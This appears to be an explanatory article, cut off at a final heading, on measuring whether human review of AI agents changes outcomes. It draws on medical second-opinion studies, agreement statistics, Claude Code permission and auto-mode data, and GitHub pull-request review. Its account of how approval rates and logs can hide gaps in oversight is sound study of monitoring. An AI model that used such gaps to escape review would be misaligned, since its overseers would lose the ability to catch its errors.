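# Measuring how often human review changes an AI agent's outcome

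## What a review step can do to an outcome

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools to take actions, such as running code, editing files, sending messages or placing orders. Many agents work under a rule that a person must check what they do, and governments have started to ask for such rules. For example, Singapore's 2026 framework for agents tells organisations to define significant checkpoints that require human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI*. Organisations can show fairly easily that a check took place, but they seldom measure whether it changed the result or whether the change was an improvement, which are harder to find out.

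*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of the research up to August 2026, describes four parts of an agent: the model; the harness, which is the software that gives the model its context, tools and credentials; the environment that the actions change; and the person or institution that delegates the authority to act. Approval gates belong to the harness, so two companies can run the same model and get different results because they review it differently. To learn what the review contributes, one has to compare the same system with and without it.

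### Where a person can review an agent

A review step is a point at which a person may approve, edit, reject or stop what the agent has done or is about to do. The earliest is plan review, where the agent lists the steps it intends to take and the person can change the list before the agent acts. Mistakes are easy to fix at this stage, but the reviewer has little evidence to judge by because most of the possible problems have not happened yet.

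Later, the harness can pause before a single action, such as a payment or a deletion, until a person approves it. Zhu and Cai warn that approval requests can come too often, be too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered. The person can also inspect the finished work, usually alongside a record of the agent's steps. This is easiest for software, because a reviewer can see exactly which lines changed, run tests and undo the change. Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Zhu and Cai discuss, combines plan review, action approval and a final check in one interface.

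Finally, a person can examine a sample of outputs afterwards. The lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that monitoring can cover every output or only selected samples (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science). Reviewing a sample often comes too late to change the sampled cases, so it mostly helps with future ones. If one in ten of the sampled outputs has the same fault, someone can fix the agent.

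### Second opinions in medicine

Pathologists diagnose disease from tissue on slides, and radiologists diagnose it from scans. In both fields, a second reader may interpret the slide or scan after the first.

*The Driver Role of Pathologists in Endocrine Oncology* explains that a pathologist may seek a second opinion on a rare tumour, a clinician may request one because the diagnosis does not fit the patient, or the patient may ask for one. Policy can also require a second opinion. The hospital in *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer* re-read the slides of every breast cancer patient originally diagnosed elsewhere. Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions*, compared a dozen rules for breast biopsies. Some rules gave every case a second reader, while others required one only for particular first diagnoses,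 for cases the first reader found difficult, or when the laboratory's policy called for it.

The study simulated consultation by combining the readings of 115 pathologists who had worked separately. If the first two readings agreed, that diagnosis stood. If they differed, the researchers added a third pathologist's independent reading and took the majority diagnosis, or the middle one if all three differed.

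*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) describes several procedures that radiologists call double reading. Two radiologists may read a scan together and reach a consensus. Or the second may read the scan after the first, with or without seeing the first report. A sub-specialist may review a generalist's report. Some screening programmes send a case for further study if either reader finds something suspicious. Others use arbitration, in which a third reader or a panel decides when two readers disagree. At the breast screening sites in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, the first reader worked alone, the second could look at the first reader's opinion, and one or more radiologists arbitrated disagreements about whether to recall the woman for more tests.

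For measurement, this is very close to reviewing an agent. One party makes a judgment, another may change it, and someone then acts on the result. The triggers for review are also similar. An organisation can review every action, only risky kinds, or only those where the agent reports doubt. One difference is that an agent may already have altered the thing its reviewer is looking at, whereas a slide stays the same while two pathologists study it. Another is that a hospital's second reader usually has at least as much training as the first, but an organisation can't assume the same of a person checking an agent's code.

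### Five possible results

Suppose an output is either right or wrong before review, and either right or wrong after it. A right output can stay right, even if a reviewer rewords it unnecessarily. Such edits matter for the statistics because they count as interventions without changing the outcome.

A review step makes a correction when it turns a wrong output into a right one. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes an example. A human working with a team of agents noticed that the measurement positions sat on a 0.05 mm grid, although the configured minimum step was 0.01 mm. One of the agents then fixed the underlying code.

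Review can also make a right output wrong, which is an introduced error. The humans in the X-ray experiments made mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. These mistakes didn't replace anything correct, but they entered the work the same way an introduced error does, through a person with the authority to intervene. The lead agent caught both. If the person had had the last word, as is more usual, they might well have gone uncorrected.

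The remaining outputs are wrong before review and still wrong after it. Often the reviewer approves them. In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking an agent's work from a wordy record of its steps missed small errors with large effects. A reviewer may also notice a problem but replace the wrong answer with a different wrong answer. The error count is the same in both cases, but the second reviewer did find the problem and may need better information more than closer attention.

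*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a general framework for human oversight that came out of the Dagstuhl seminar. It defines oversight as something people do deliberately, with the aim of "sufficiently mitigating risks" when an organisation uses an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harms arising from the system's operations. Errors introduced by reviewers fit into this framework, though slightly awkwardly.

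Nothing in that definition mentions harm that the overseer causes. It comes up in the authors' explanation of "effective", where they describe three increasingly demanding forms of success:

- Handover: a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the edge of its competence.
- Error detection: a person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it.
- Synergy: a person intervenes on wrong outputs and trusts good ones, up to the point where the two together outperform either alone.

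In their discussion of synergy, Gaube and colleagues say that oversight reduces the risks introduced by human intervention as well as those of the AI. The human risks seem to belong earlier, because someone whose only job is to detect errors can overturn correct outputs just as easily. Introduced errors therefore need to be counted under error detection too.

### Deciding who was right

An edit log shows that a reviewer changed something, but sorting the changes into corrections, introduced errors and swaps requires a reference standard, meaning later or better evidence that shows who was right.

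Medicine has some good ways to check whether a reading was right. Markus and colleagues (1990), whose study Geijer and Geijer include, compared readings of 60 barium enemas, a type of bowel X-ray, with colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks at the bowel directly. Surgery and long follow-up serve the same purpose. Tissue slides often have no more direct check, so Elmore and colleagues relied on a panel of three experienced breast pathologists. The three read each of 240 biopsies independently and then agreed on a diagnosis through a modified Delphi procedure, a structured method for reaching consensus. Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, did the same for 240 pigmented skin lesions. A panel is weaker evidence than a colonoscopy, and if the panel is mistaken, a pathologist who got the case right is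 counted as wrong.

If a study assumes that the second reader is right, every change counts as a correction, and introduced errors are impossible by definition. In the studies of sub-specialists that Geijer and Geijer reviewed, the second reader was also the reference standard, and they warn that this may have biased the results. Reviewers do raise false alarms. *An Analysis of Diagnostic Discrepancies in the Pathology Departments* (Salem, Abdulvahab and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 cases that two English departments had brought to their discrepancy meetings. In six of them, the meetings had concluded that there was no discrepancy.

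For an agent, the reference standard might be a test that neither the agent nor the reviewer has seen. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, the test checks whether the database ends up in the state that the task's rules require, regardless of whether the agent reports success. Zhu and Cai point out, however, that a software test suite covers only part of what the program should do, and that tests written by the agent can share its mistaken assumptions.

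The effect of a correction is harder to measure when new evidence arrives during the case, which does not happen with slides. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes an audit of corrections made partway through a clinical AI's work. The auditors draft each correction from the evidence available when the error occurred, but judge what the system does next on the evidence that has arrived by then, because advice that was right at first can become outdated as new test results come in. Annotators see the alternative continuations one at a time, in random order and without labels, so that they cannot favour the corrected version. An audit like this can find that a correction repaired the error but the case still went badly, so review's effect on the outcome has to be judged by the state of the case at the end.

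### The same number of changes, two different outcomes

In a hypothetical example, an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewer A changes 60 of the outputs, correcting 40 errors, introducing 15 new ones, and replacing 5 wrong answers with other wrong answers. Reviewer B also changes 60 of the same 1,000 outputs.

| Before review | After review | Result | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
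|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Stays right | 885 | 865 |
| Wrong | Right | Correction | 40 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Introduced error | 15 | 35 |
| Wrong | Wrong, but different | Swap | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong, as before | Untouched error | 55 | 75 |
| | | **Errors after review** | **75** | **115** |

Reviewer A corrects 40 of the 100 errors and introduces 15, leaving 75. The intervention rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer changes, is 6%, and the error rate falls from 10% to 7.5%. This drop of 2.5 percentage points is the net correction, which is corrections minus introduced errors, as a share of all cases reviewed. Reviewer B has the same intervention rate but corrects 20 errors and introduces 35, leaving 115, more than there were before the review. In principle, 60 changes could leave anywhere from 40 errors, if every change corrected an error, to 160, if every change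 made a right answer wrong.

B overturned 35 of 900 right outputs, which is under 4%, so B need not be especially careless. But there are nine right outputs for every wrong one, so even a small rate of false alarms produces a lot of them.

This can be hard to see from published rates. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) reports how often a machine corrected and introduced errors when it revised its own first diagnosis, with no person involved. On clear images in the ordinary set-up, 45.91% of the wrong first predictions became right and 11.78% of the right ones became wrong. Applied to the 1,000 outputs above, of which 100 were wrong, these rates give about 46 corrections and 106 introduced errors, so errors rise to 160. If 500 of the outputs had been wrong at the start, the same rates would have cut errors to about 329. There is no reason to expect these exact rates elsewhere, but whether review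 reduces errors always depends on how often the agent is wrong to begin with, as well as on the reviewer.

The effect of review also depends on which cases are reviewed. When Elmore and colleagues gave every breast biopsy a second reader, misclassification fell from 24.7% to 18.1%. Piepkorn and colleagues tried a narrower rule on skin lesions, with a second opinion only when the first reader had diagnosed the most invasive class of melanoma. For patients who really had that class, such a rule can only do harm, because a second and third reader may overturn a correct diagnosis but nobody reviews an incorrect one. Misclassification in this group rose from 27.9% to 33.6%. It fell from 57.2% to 52.6% for patients with thin invasive melanomas, and the overall rate barely changed, from 47.9% to 48.0%.

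This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad, which is often false. In a study listed by Geijer and Geijer, Murphy and colleagues (2010) had two radiologists independently read bowel scans from 186 patients. One reader found 11 cancers and raised 5 false alarms, while two readers found 12 cancers and raised 10. The second reader added a net four errors, with five more false alarms and one fewer missed cancer, but most patients would probably still want that twelfth cancer found.

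## Disagreement between first and second readers

The disagreement rate is the share of cases in which the second reader's conclusion differs from the first reader's, regardless of who is right. It is the easiest thing to measure about a second reading because it requires only the two reports, not a reference standard. Hospitals have published many of these rates, and people often treat them as error rates. For example, Nosé, Fatheree and colleagues (2015) collected discrepancies between two pathologists "as a way of estimating the error rate" for a College of American Pathologists guideline, whose methods they describe in *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology*.

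### Disagreement and error

If a case has a right answer and two readers give different ones, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement rate doesn't show which, and it leaves out every case where both made the same mistake. Suppose two radiologists look for tumours on the same 1,000 scans and each gets 100 wrong. If they never go wrong on the same scan, they disagree on 200. If they go wrong on exactly the same scans, they never disagree. Each has an error rate of 10% either way. For any yes-or-no question:

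disagreement rate = first reader's error rate + second reader's error rate − 2 × share of cases both get wrong

It is safe to treat the disagreement rate as the first reader's error rate only if the second reader never makes a mistake. The two readers' error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate, so if they differ on 20% of cases, their average error rate is at least 10%. It could be much higher if they make many of the same errors.

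Geijer and Geijer reviewed a study in which Quekel and colleagues (2001) had radiologists look for lung cancer on chest X-rays. A single reader found 33% of the cancers, and two independent readers together found 46%. Both readers missed the other 54%, so they didn't disagree about whether those cancers were there.

The formula also assumes that there is a right answer. *Clinician consensus on "Inappropriate" presentations to the Emergency Department* describes 136 hospital visits on which two doctors had disagreed about whether the patient should have come to the emergency department. Three more clinicians then reviewed the same files. One emergency consultant called 51% of the visits inappropriate, another 40%, and a nurse 11%. No later test could show which of them was right, since they presumably differed about what an emergency department is for. Similarly, there may be no way to test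 whether a reviewer was right to rewrite an agent's email because it sounded too blunt.

### Why the rate varies so much

Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 radiology studies, in which the rate of significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% to 22%. They attributed most of this variation to differences in the studies' settings.

The second readers' expertise alone can't explain the range of disagreement rates, because specialists did the second reading at both ends of it. At the low end, neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and spine, re-read 1,081 emergency head scans and found four clinically significant errors (Jordan and colleagues, 2006). At the high end, a paediatric radiologist reviewed 773 cases referred to a children's hospital and had major disagreements with 22% of the original reports (Eakins and colleagues, 2012). Emergency departments presumably do many head scans that turn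 out normal, whereas a child referred to a specialist hospital is more likely to have something complicated. When another paediatric radiologist re-read 3,865 X-rays of children's arms and legs, with a second radiologist arbitrating differences, the error rate was only 2.7% (Bisset and colleagues, 2014).

Raab and colleagues (2008) tested the effect of case selection more directly, in a pathology study that appears in the College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology* (2015), a set of slides on the guideline. A random review of 5% of cases found discrepancies in 195 of 7,444 (2.6%), while a review of selected types of case found them in 50 of 380 (13.2%). The relative gap was wider for major discrepancies, at 0.36% against 3.2%. An organisation that reviews only an agent's riskiest actions should expect a similar rise in the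 discrepancy rate, and it can't assume that this rate applies to the agent's other actions.

Expertise also matters, although its effect is hard to separate from that of case selection. Babiarz and Yousem (2012) had neuroradiologists re-read 1,000 of one another's cases and found clinically significant discrepancies in 2.0%. Zan and colleagues (2010) found clinically important differences in 7.7% of 4,534 cases when specialist neuroradiologists re-read scans that radiologists elsewhere had reported. The specialists' expertise may explain the higher rate, and later evidence, where it existed, mostly favoured their readings. But patients who change hospitals may also have more difficult conditions, and Geijer and Geijer point out that Babiarz and Yousem's readers all worked at the same institution. Colleagues may have learned to notice and overlook the same things.

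Bell and Patel (2014) come closer to isolating the second reader's expertise. They studied body scans that non-specialists had reported after hours. Core members of the abdominal imaging division re-read 742 of them and found major discrepancies in 4.4%. Radiologists with a looser attachment to the division re-read another 561 and found them in 2.0%. In a study of 1,071 abdominal scans, Lauritzen and colleagues (2016) also found that important changes were more common when an abdominal specialist was the second reader, and less common when a specialist had read the scan first.

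Readers with more expertise probably notice more errors. But they also decide what belongs in the report, which can inflate the discrepancy rate, as Geijer and Geijer note.

### Minor and major disagreements

The rate of disagreement also depends on how large a difference has to be before it counts. In a study of 512 abdominal and pelvic scans of injured patients, Yoon and colleagues (2002) found that the second reader differed from the first on 30%, but that patients' care changed in only 2.3%. Even a disagreement classed as major does not always change treatment. When Gollub and colleagues (1999) compared original and repeat readings of cancer patients' scans, they found major disagreements in 17% of 143 cases, while treatment changed in 3%.

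Kronz, Westra and Epstein (1999), in *Mandatory second opinion surgical pathology at a large referral hospital*, studied 6,171 cases in which pathologists at Johns Hopkins re-examined the slides of patients arriving from other hospitals. They counted a diagnosis as changed only if the new one meant a major change in treatment or prognosis, and they excluded changes to a tumour's grade or stage. Second opinions changed 86 diagnoses, or 1.4%. The rate was 9.5% for the membranes lining the body's cavities, 5.1% for the female reproductive tract and 0.6% for the lung, so it varied with the type of case even within one hospital and under one definition.

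For breast cases, the figure was also 1.4%. Khazai, Middleton and colleagues, in *Breast pathology second review identifies clinically significant discrepancies*, report a rate of over 10% in 1,970 breast referrals. They compared more features of the reports, including the tumour's grade, which probably explains much of the gap. Mehrad, Chernock and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic discrepancies in mandatory slide review of extradepartmental head and neck cases*, report that the rate of major changes in earlier pathology studies ranged from about 0.6% to 5.8%.

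The guideline itself, *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology* (Nakhleh, Nosé and colleagues, 2016), has the broadest collection of pathology figures. The College of American Pathologists reports a median discrepancy rate of 18.3% across 116 studies and a median major discrepancy rate of 5.9% across 78. The median discrepancy rate was 10.9% for reviews within one institution and 23.0% for reviews of another institution's cases. For major discrepancies, the medians were 1.2% and 7.4%, a sixfold difference. Disagreement was also more common in Zan's outside reports than among colleagues in Babiarz and Yousem.

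These medians give a small study as much weight as a large one. Nosé and colleagues instead pooled the cases from nearly the same literature and found a discrepancy rate of 5.3% in about 513,000 cases and a major discrepancy rate of 2.5% in about 179,000. The overall rate is less than a third of the 18.3% median because larger studies tend to find less disagreement. Small studies may more often focus on diagnoses already suspected of being unreliable. The 18.3% therefore describes a typical published study, while 5.3% is closer to the rate for a typical slide.

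*Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026), an updated guideline from the College of American Pathologists, gives "error rates" from 0.1% to 10.0%, depending on case type and review method. The method of a later review can't change how often the first reader was wrong, so at least some of that range must reflect differences in the reviewing. In 2015 the College had already advised against using such rates to compare laboratories, partly because definitions of error and the sensitivity of review differ. It also suggested that a group that finds discrepancies in fewer than one in 1,000 cases may not be reviewing sensitively enough. Similarly, if reviewers almost never disagree with an AI agent, the agent may be very good, or the reviewers may not be checking its work carefully enough.

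### Whether more disagreement means more error

If disagreement were a good substitute for error, the two would at least rise and fall together. A few studies in the College's slides allow a rough check, because they compare review before a pathology report goes out with review afterwards.

In Lind and colleagues (1995), pathologists disagreed on 14.1% of cases reviewed beforehand and 13.0% of cases reviewed afterwards. Significant disagreements were less common in the cases reviewed beforehand (1.2%) than in those reviewed afterwards (1.7%). The differences are small and may be due to chance, but someone who saw only the overall rates would have guessed wrong about which set of cases had more serious problems.

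Renshaw and Gould (2006) compared disagreements with amended reports, which a department corrects after issuing them. Pathologists disagreed on 4.8% of cases and amended 0.0% of the reports when review came before the report, compared with 7.2% and 0.5% when it came afterwards. Both figures rose together this time, but the second group still had about 14 disagreements for every amended report. The pathologists evidently didn't think most of the differences were worth correcting.

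This is a limited test. Pathologists who settle a difference before the report goes out have nothing left to amend, so the 0.0% is partly a result of the timing. An amendment also shows only that the department came to prefer a different answer, not that the original was wrong.

In another analysis, Renshaw and Gould looked at which cases the amended reports came from. Reviewing every case with a non-diagnostic, atypical or suspicious result would have covered 4% of cases and caught 14% of the amended reports. Reviewing all breast, gynaecological and endocrine material, along with non-gynaecological cell samples, would have covered 26.9% of cases and caught 88%. Cases with doubtful results were amended more often than average, but most of the amended reports had no such result. A rule that sends an agent's work to a person only when the agent reports low confidence could likewise miss most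 of the work that needs changing.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two readers will sometimes agree by luck, especially if nearly all the cases are normal and both say "normal" nearly every time. Kappa is a statistic that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the readers would match if each answered at random but gave each answer as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

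In a made-up example, two pathologists read two sets of 100 slides. About half the slides in the first set look abnormal, and about a tenth in the second.

| | Half abnormal | A tenth abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Both say abnormal | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first says abnormal | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says abnormal | 5 | 5 |
| Both say normal | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
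| **Kappa** | **0.80** | **0.44** |

In the second set, each pathologist calls 10 of the 100 slides abnormal. If they chose those slides at random, both would say "abnormal" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "normal" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement of 90% is 8 points above chance out of a possible 18, so kappa is 0.44. The disagreement rate is 10% in both sets, but in the second set the pathologists agree on only 5 of the 15 slides that at least one of them called abnormal.

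Nosé and colleagues found kappas from 0.16 to 0.97 in 27 pathology studies. Examples in the College's slides show that pathologists agree better about things they can measure than about where to divide a gradual change into categories. For ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts, kappa was 0.87 for the size of the tumour and 0.7 for how abnormal the cell nuclei looked. It was 0.55 for whether a thyroid sample was malignant, and only 0.25 to 0.27 for sorting changes in the lining of the gullet into three categories. The College's 2026 update mentions a study in which a grading scheme with fewer categories produced better agreement. A form with more options gives readers more ways to disagree, even if they see the same thing.

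Kappa can be fairly high even when readers seldom agree on which cases contain errors. In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, two reviewers independently read the records of 2,064 consultations in English general practices. They classified each as having no new diagnosis, an accurate new diagnosis, or a missed opportunity to diagnose. They agreed on 79.4% of the records, with a kappa of 0.63. But of the 207 consultations where at least one reviewer saw a missed opportunity, both saw one in only 35 (16.9%). Nearly all of their agreement was about consultations where neither saw a problem. A count of mistakes based on such reviews would therefore depend heavily on whether one reviewer's opinion was enough.

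Kappa can also be very misleading when errors are rare. *Multidimensional Evaluation of Guideline-Based Generative Artificial Intelligence Responses in Traditional Chinese* describes two raters who checked 51 chatbot answers about an inner-ear disease against medical guidelines. They agreed on 50, and the authors caution that such lopsided ratings need care. Suppose one rater marks a single answer as wrong and the other marks none. They agree 98% of the time, but chance agreement is also 98%, so kappa is exactly zero. An agent that is usually right will produce data like this, so publishing the full table of counts is better than publishing percentage agreement or kappa alone.

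### A lesion that divides experts

Agreement on breast biopsies varies widely with the diagnosis. In *Progress in Medicine* (2015), the pathologist Andrew Beck highlighted a study from that year by Joann Elmore and colleagues. Agreement in the study was 96% for invasive breast cancer but only 48% for atypia, meaning cells that look abnormal but are not cancer.

Pathologists don't agree with their own earlier diagnoses much more often than they agree with each other's. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists reread biopsies at least several months after first diagnosing them. They gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 53% of biopsies with atypia. Some of the disagreement between two readers would therefore have appeared even if the same person had read the slide twice, so less skilled pathologists can't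 be blamed for all of it.

In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024) asked thirteen members of a national committee for breast pathology in the UK and Ireland whether atypia was present in ten biopsies. The researchers chose these biopsies because a local group had already failed to agree on them, so the results describe borderline cases, not breast pathology in general. Under UK guidelines, a woman without atypia returns to routine screening, while a woman with this type of atypia has a further procedure and, if that finds no cancer, a mammogram every year for five years.

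The experts' overall agreement was 64.1%. They cast 84 of their 130 votes for atypia, so two votes would match by chance about 54% of the time, and kappa was just 0.22. They were unanimous on two biopsies and split 7–6 on two others. Some treated a loss of the cells' normal orientation as a sign of atypia, while others treated it as a sign of no atypia.

The committee then held two meetings to discuss the cases and voted again, with fewer people taking part.

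| Biopsy | Votes for and against atypia, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0–13 | 0–11 |
| 4 | 7–6 | 3–6 |
| 5 | 9–4 | 11–0 |
| 7 | 10–3 | 3–6 |
| 10 | 7–6 | 5–4 |

Overall agreement rose to 77.2%, but two of the majorities had reversed. On biopsy 7, at least three of the nine remaining experts must have changed their minds. On biopsy 4, nobody may have done so, since the second result is exactly what would have happened if four of the seven people who saw atypia had been absent.

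This is a problem for any study that uses an expert panel as its reference standard. A pathologist who saw atypia in biopsy 7 would have been right by the first vote and wrong by the second. Smaller panels are even less stable. If three of these thirteen experts were chosen at random and voted before any discussion, their majority would call a biopsy with a 7–6 split atypical 56% of the time. Two such panels would contradict each other about half the time. Even with a 10–3 split, a panel of three would disagree with the larger group's majority about one time in nine. Discussion can bring a panel to a single answer, but that answer may depend on who attended or on members deferring to a confident colleague.

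Follow-up doesn't provide a reliable reference standard in this case. All ten women later had further tissue removed, which was benign, and had a normal mammogram the following year. The outcome was the same for the biopsy that all thirteen experts called atypical and the one that none of them did. The absence of cancer a year later doesn't show whether the cells in the original sample were atypical, and the biopsy itself may have removed the abnormal area. El Sheikh and colleagues concluded that the existing category of atypia was too narrow for what pathologists were seeing and argued for a broader definition. More careful reading under the old definition would probably not have settled these cases.

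Studies that score reviewers against a panel can at least publish the panelists' original, independent votes and report split cases separately. If seven experts vote one way and six the other, a reviewer who sides with the six has disagreed with the panel, but it is hard to call that an error.

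## Approval, edit and rejection rates for AI agents

The closest equivalent to a disagreement rate for AI agents is the intervention rate, the share of an agent's outputs or actions that a reviewer edits, rejects or stops. Neither rate requires a reference standard, so a company can compute the intervention rate from ordinary logs. But a second pathologist normally has to write down a diagnosis, while someone approving an agent's action may only have to press a key. Unlike a matching diagnosis, an approval doesn't show that the reviewer reached the same conclusion, only that they didn't object.

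### What to log

Reviewers can respond to an agent in several ways, and each has its own rate.

| Response | Rate | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approvals ÷ requests shown | Every request, the decision, and whether a person or a saved rule made it |
| Edit | Outputs changed ÷ outputs reviewed | The versions before and after review, and who made each change |
| Reject | Rejections ÷ requests or outputs reviewed | The decision and the reason for it |
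| Interrupt | Interruptions ÷ turns | When each turn started and stopped, and why |
| Switch off the prompts | Actions run without a prompt ÷ all actions | The permission settings at the time of each action |

A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. These rates have different denominators, so adding or ranking them makes little sense. Even a low rate per request can mean frequent intervention. Someone who rejects 3% of requests, each independently, has about a 78% chance of rejecting at least one in a session with 50 requests.

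Edits are the hardest to log properly. If a reviewer asks the agent to fix something and it does, the record may show only that the agent changed its own work.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's permission by default before running a command or modifying a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

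The rejection rate fell from 7% to 3% in five months. The agent may have improved, or users may have become less careful. The people answering the prompts may also have changed, because in March Anthropic introduced auto mode, which lets a program decide whether to allow each action.

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently look at some of what the agent shows them. A much lower rejection rate for commands could still be appropriate. A user might reject a good plan because they prefer a different design, whereas a command that runs the project's tests is nearly always fine.

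Many actions never produce a permission prompt. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses these prompts, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance. Anthropic found that many of these rules are very broad, with 5% allowing any shell command and another 43% allowing anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is practically the same.

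An approval rate leaves out the actions an agent takes without prompting the user. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 600 of them without a prompt, and the user rejects 12 of the other 400. The approval rate is 97%, but the user has seen at most 40% of all the actions and stopped 1.2% of the total.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, Claude Code generally asks for permission only after the program blocks something, so later approval rates won't be comparable with the 97%.

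### Experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A user who approves every action in advance seldom needs to interrupt, while a user who lets the agent run has to step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, and it means a company could easily be misled by logging only one kind of intervention. It might think oversight was disappearing if it logged only rejected prompts, or that oversight had nearly doubled if it logged only interruptions.

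The comparison doesn't show that experience caused the change. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily probably already differed from other users when they signed up.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent that has not made a mistake. Anthropic used its own model to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had already received enough help to continue alone, and in 5%, the requirements changed partway through the task.

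Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. The user's answer may change the outcome as much as a rejection would, but it doesn't count as an intervention. An agent that asks before doing something doubtful will therefore have a lower intervention rate than one that goes ahead until somebody stops it.

### Code changes on GitHub

The best public records of how people treat an agent's finished work come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. People propose changes to a project by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers can discuss it and ask for revisions before they merge it or close it without merging. Coding agents now write many pull requests, usually because a person asked them to.

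In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers created with Claude Code in early 2025, just after its release.

| Outcome | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged without revision | 261 | 46% |
| Merged after revision | 214 | 38% |
| Closed without merging | 92 | 16% |

The intervention rate is 16% if only rejections count, and 54% if revisions count too. The higher figure probably overstates what reviewers did, because the researchers counted any change after the first submission as a revision, whoever made it. Claude co-authored 41% of the revised pull requests, and some revisions only added features. Still, 102 of the 214 revised pull requests included a bug fix, so a reviewer, a test or the agent had found a fault in the original.

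Much of this revision also has little to do with AI. The same developers' own pull requests were merged somewhat more often than Claude Code's (91.0% against 83.8%), but a similar share of the merged ones needed no revision (58.5% against 54.9%).

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, looked more specifically for reviewers' influence and found less of it. They inspected 364 merged pull requests from five coding agents. The agent had revised its work after a reviewer's feedback in 28 of them, and a reviewer had added changes directly in another 28, which together make up 15.4% of the sample. They found no sign of either in 79.1%. The agents and projects differed from those in the Claude Code study, but the narrower definition probably accounts for much of the gap between 15.4% and that study's 45.1%.

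In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found that 61.4% had no recorded review. AI agents were the only reviewers of about 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%. The researchers point out that a maintainer may read the code without leaving a comment.

A human comment on a pull request isn't always a review. In projects with pull requests from both people and agents, about 30% of each kind had some human participation. But 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests.

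Human review of agents' merged pull requests has become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the histories of 2,860 projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had received no human review. By February 2026 this share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human-written pull requests. The next table shows who took part in reviews of merged pull requests, averaged across projects over the whole period, including the early months when reviews were rarer.

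| People in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who opened the pull request | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agent-written code gets less independent review than human-written code depends on who counts as its author. If the agent counts as a tool, the developer who used it is checking their own work, and only 25.4% of agent-written pull requests had an independent reviewer, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. If the agent counts as the author, that developer is an independent reviewer, and the share rises to 65.5%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The developer didn't write the code, but they may have told the agent how to write it and may want it merged, so they probably fall somewhere between an author and an independent reviewer.

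### Whether 97% approval means a rubber stamp

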